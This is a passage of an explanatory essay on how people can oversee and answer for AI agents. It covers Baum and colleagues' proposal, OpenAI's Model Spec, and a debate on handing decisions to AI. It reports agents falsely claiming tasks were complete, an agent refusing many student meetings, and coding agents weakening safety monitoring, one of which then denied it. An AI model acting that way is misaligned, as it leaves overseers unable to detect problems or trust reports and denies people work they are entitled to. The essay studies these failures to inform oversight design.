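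The proposal has three technical requirements. The person overseeing the agent must be able to give it reasons that allow exceptions, not just a list of rules. The records must let her compare the agent's behaviour with the agenda, and her revisions must take effect quickly and reliably. Current agents may not meet these requirements. Baum and colleagues cite a live test that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. They conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet the requirements.

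Inspection also takes time. At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and reading them all at 15 seconds each would take nearly seven hours. Reading a random sample of one in 20 would take 20 minutes. But if the agent declined 60 meetings that week, the sample would contain only about three of them, too few to show that students were losing out. Reading all 60 refusals would take 15 minutes and probably reveal the pattern. She therefore needs some idea of where to look, which she is least likely to have for harms she has not thought of.

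Article 36 thought that setting a weapon's limits in advance was not enough. Baum and colleagues add inspection and revision. This works well when the group leader can apologise to a student and find another time to meet, but a weapon may have killed somebody before the first inspection.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

Baum and colleagues also hold that the group leader must answer for what her agent does within the scope of her role. If the agent leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody foresaw, she owes the people affected an explanation, even if she wrote a good agenda and inspected its work carefully. They call this *strict answerability*, by analogy with criminal offences that require no intention or negligence.

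Having to answer is different from deserving blame, because the group leader may have a justification or an excuse. A student who went without supervision can demand an answer even if she cannot work out how the agent made its decisions.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are not answerable for what they did if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she took precautions against leaks in general. This reply is good when the type of harm is familiar but weaker when the type is new, because it is then hard to say what precaution she could have taken.

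If the agent leaked the draft because its software ignored a sound agenda, the company that provided it must answer for the leak too. Baum and colleagues think she and the company can each be fully answerable, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. So somebody always owes the victims an explanation, though the victims may still have to find out who should pay. In practice, a university might treat the person who has to explain as the person to blame, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

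Baum and colleagues also worry about an illusion of control. Agendas and inspection records look like evidence of control whether or not anyone uses them, and they could become "oversight theatre" that satisfies a regulator but changes nothing. Their proposal makes this easier to detect but does not prevent it. A user could test the agenda by putting students first in it and running last week's mail through the agent again. If the agent still declined as many students, the agenda would not be controlling that part of its work.

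### Instructions and inference in OpenAI's models

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, so even a model that aims at aligned control starts from the words of its instructions.

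In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns that a model that obeys only literally fails in situations nobody foresaw, while one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants risks paternalism. In one example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, and place the order if it is. An explicit system would order the cake without asking, and a delegated one might refuse. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this, as Odysseus did.

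Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the rules are stricter when the model acts for somebody. Before booking a business trip to London, it should agree terms with the user, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline. It may not exceed them even if doing so would serve the user's interests. A user can also let it pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, though it must still stop in certain cases involving the supplier's bank details. This is ordinary delegation, because the user has set the terms.

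日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) explains that the new version also requires models to cooperate when authorised people pause, correct, replace or shut them down, even if the models are confident that those people are wrong. No instruction in a conversation can override this requirement. OpenAI has thus put obedience ahead of the model's judgement where a mistaken refusal would be hardest to correct.

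Writing such a principle down does not guarantee that models will follow it. Nine days before the revision, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents on internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent later wrongly denied having done so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but reached the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

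These cases matter for the stop command because people need to know something is wrong before they can use the command. An agent that weakens its monitoring makes problems harder to notice, even if it would obey a stop command immediately.

### Driving a car and governing a society

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly debated how much people should hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity would give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge.

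According to Newsweek, Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction explains how someone could accept AI in life-critical decisions and still oppose rule by AI. A driverless car makes such decisions whenever it brakes for a pedestrian, but its passenger decides where to go and legislators decide the traffic rules.

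The line between completing a task and setting policy is less clear when one system does the same task everywhere. A taxi driver who refuses to stop in a tunnel affects one passenger, but if the software in 100,000 cars refuses, the effect is much like that of a law no parliament has voted on. An agent that ranks applicants for every landlord in a city is likewise in effect setting housing policy, even though ranking them for one flat would just be completing a task.

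Small handovers can also add up, like the secretary agent's refusals. A city council might reasonably let AI plan the bus timetable, then check benefit claims, then draft the budget. Each step hands over only one task, but together they could leave the councillors approving decisions they no longer understand well enough to change.

A weapon that selects a target could count as completing a task a commander set, but the people at risk have not agreed to it and cannot vote the commander out. Whether something is a task therefore matters less than who sets its aims, whether the people affected have a say, and whether anyone can reverse the decision. Amodei's requirement that AI stay subject to democratic processes addresses these questions more directly than his car example does.

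### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Driving is unusually easy to keep under human control. Its rules are detailed and mostly agreed, and regulators can compare a car with a competent human driver. The laws of war are widely accepted too, but they include no formula for how much civilian harm is excessive. Article 36 argued that this takes moral judgement, so it did not want to leave the decision to software. There are also no agreed rules for how many students an AI agent may turn away.

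A car trip is also short, so most passengers want the same thing at the end as at the beginning, and a crash is immediately obvious. An agent may work for weeks while its owner's plans change, and any damage it does may become visible only after hundreds of actions. A robotaxi company can count a million similar stops and estimate how often they go wrong. An agent's long tasks differ more from one another, so success at one is weaker evidence that it will succeed at the next.

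Finally, a car can usually reach a safe place to stop within minutes. An AI agent may have no safe stopping point unless its designers created one, for example by making it copy files before deleting them. Some weapons have no safe stopping point after launch, so the operator's last chance to stop them is before firing.
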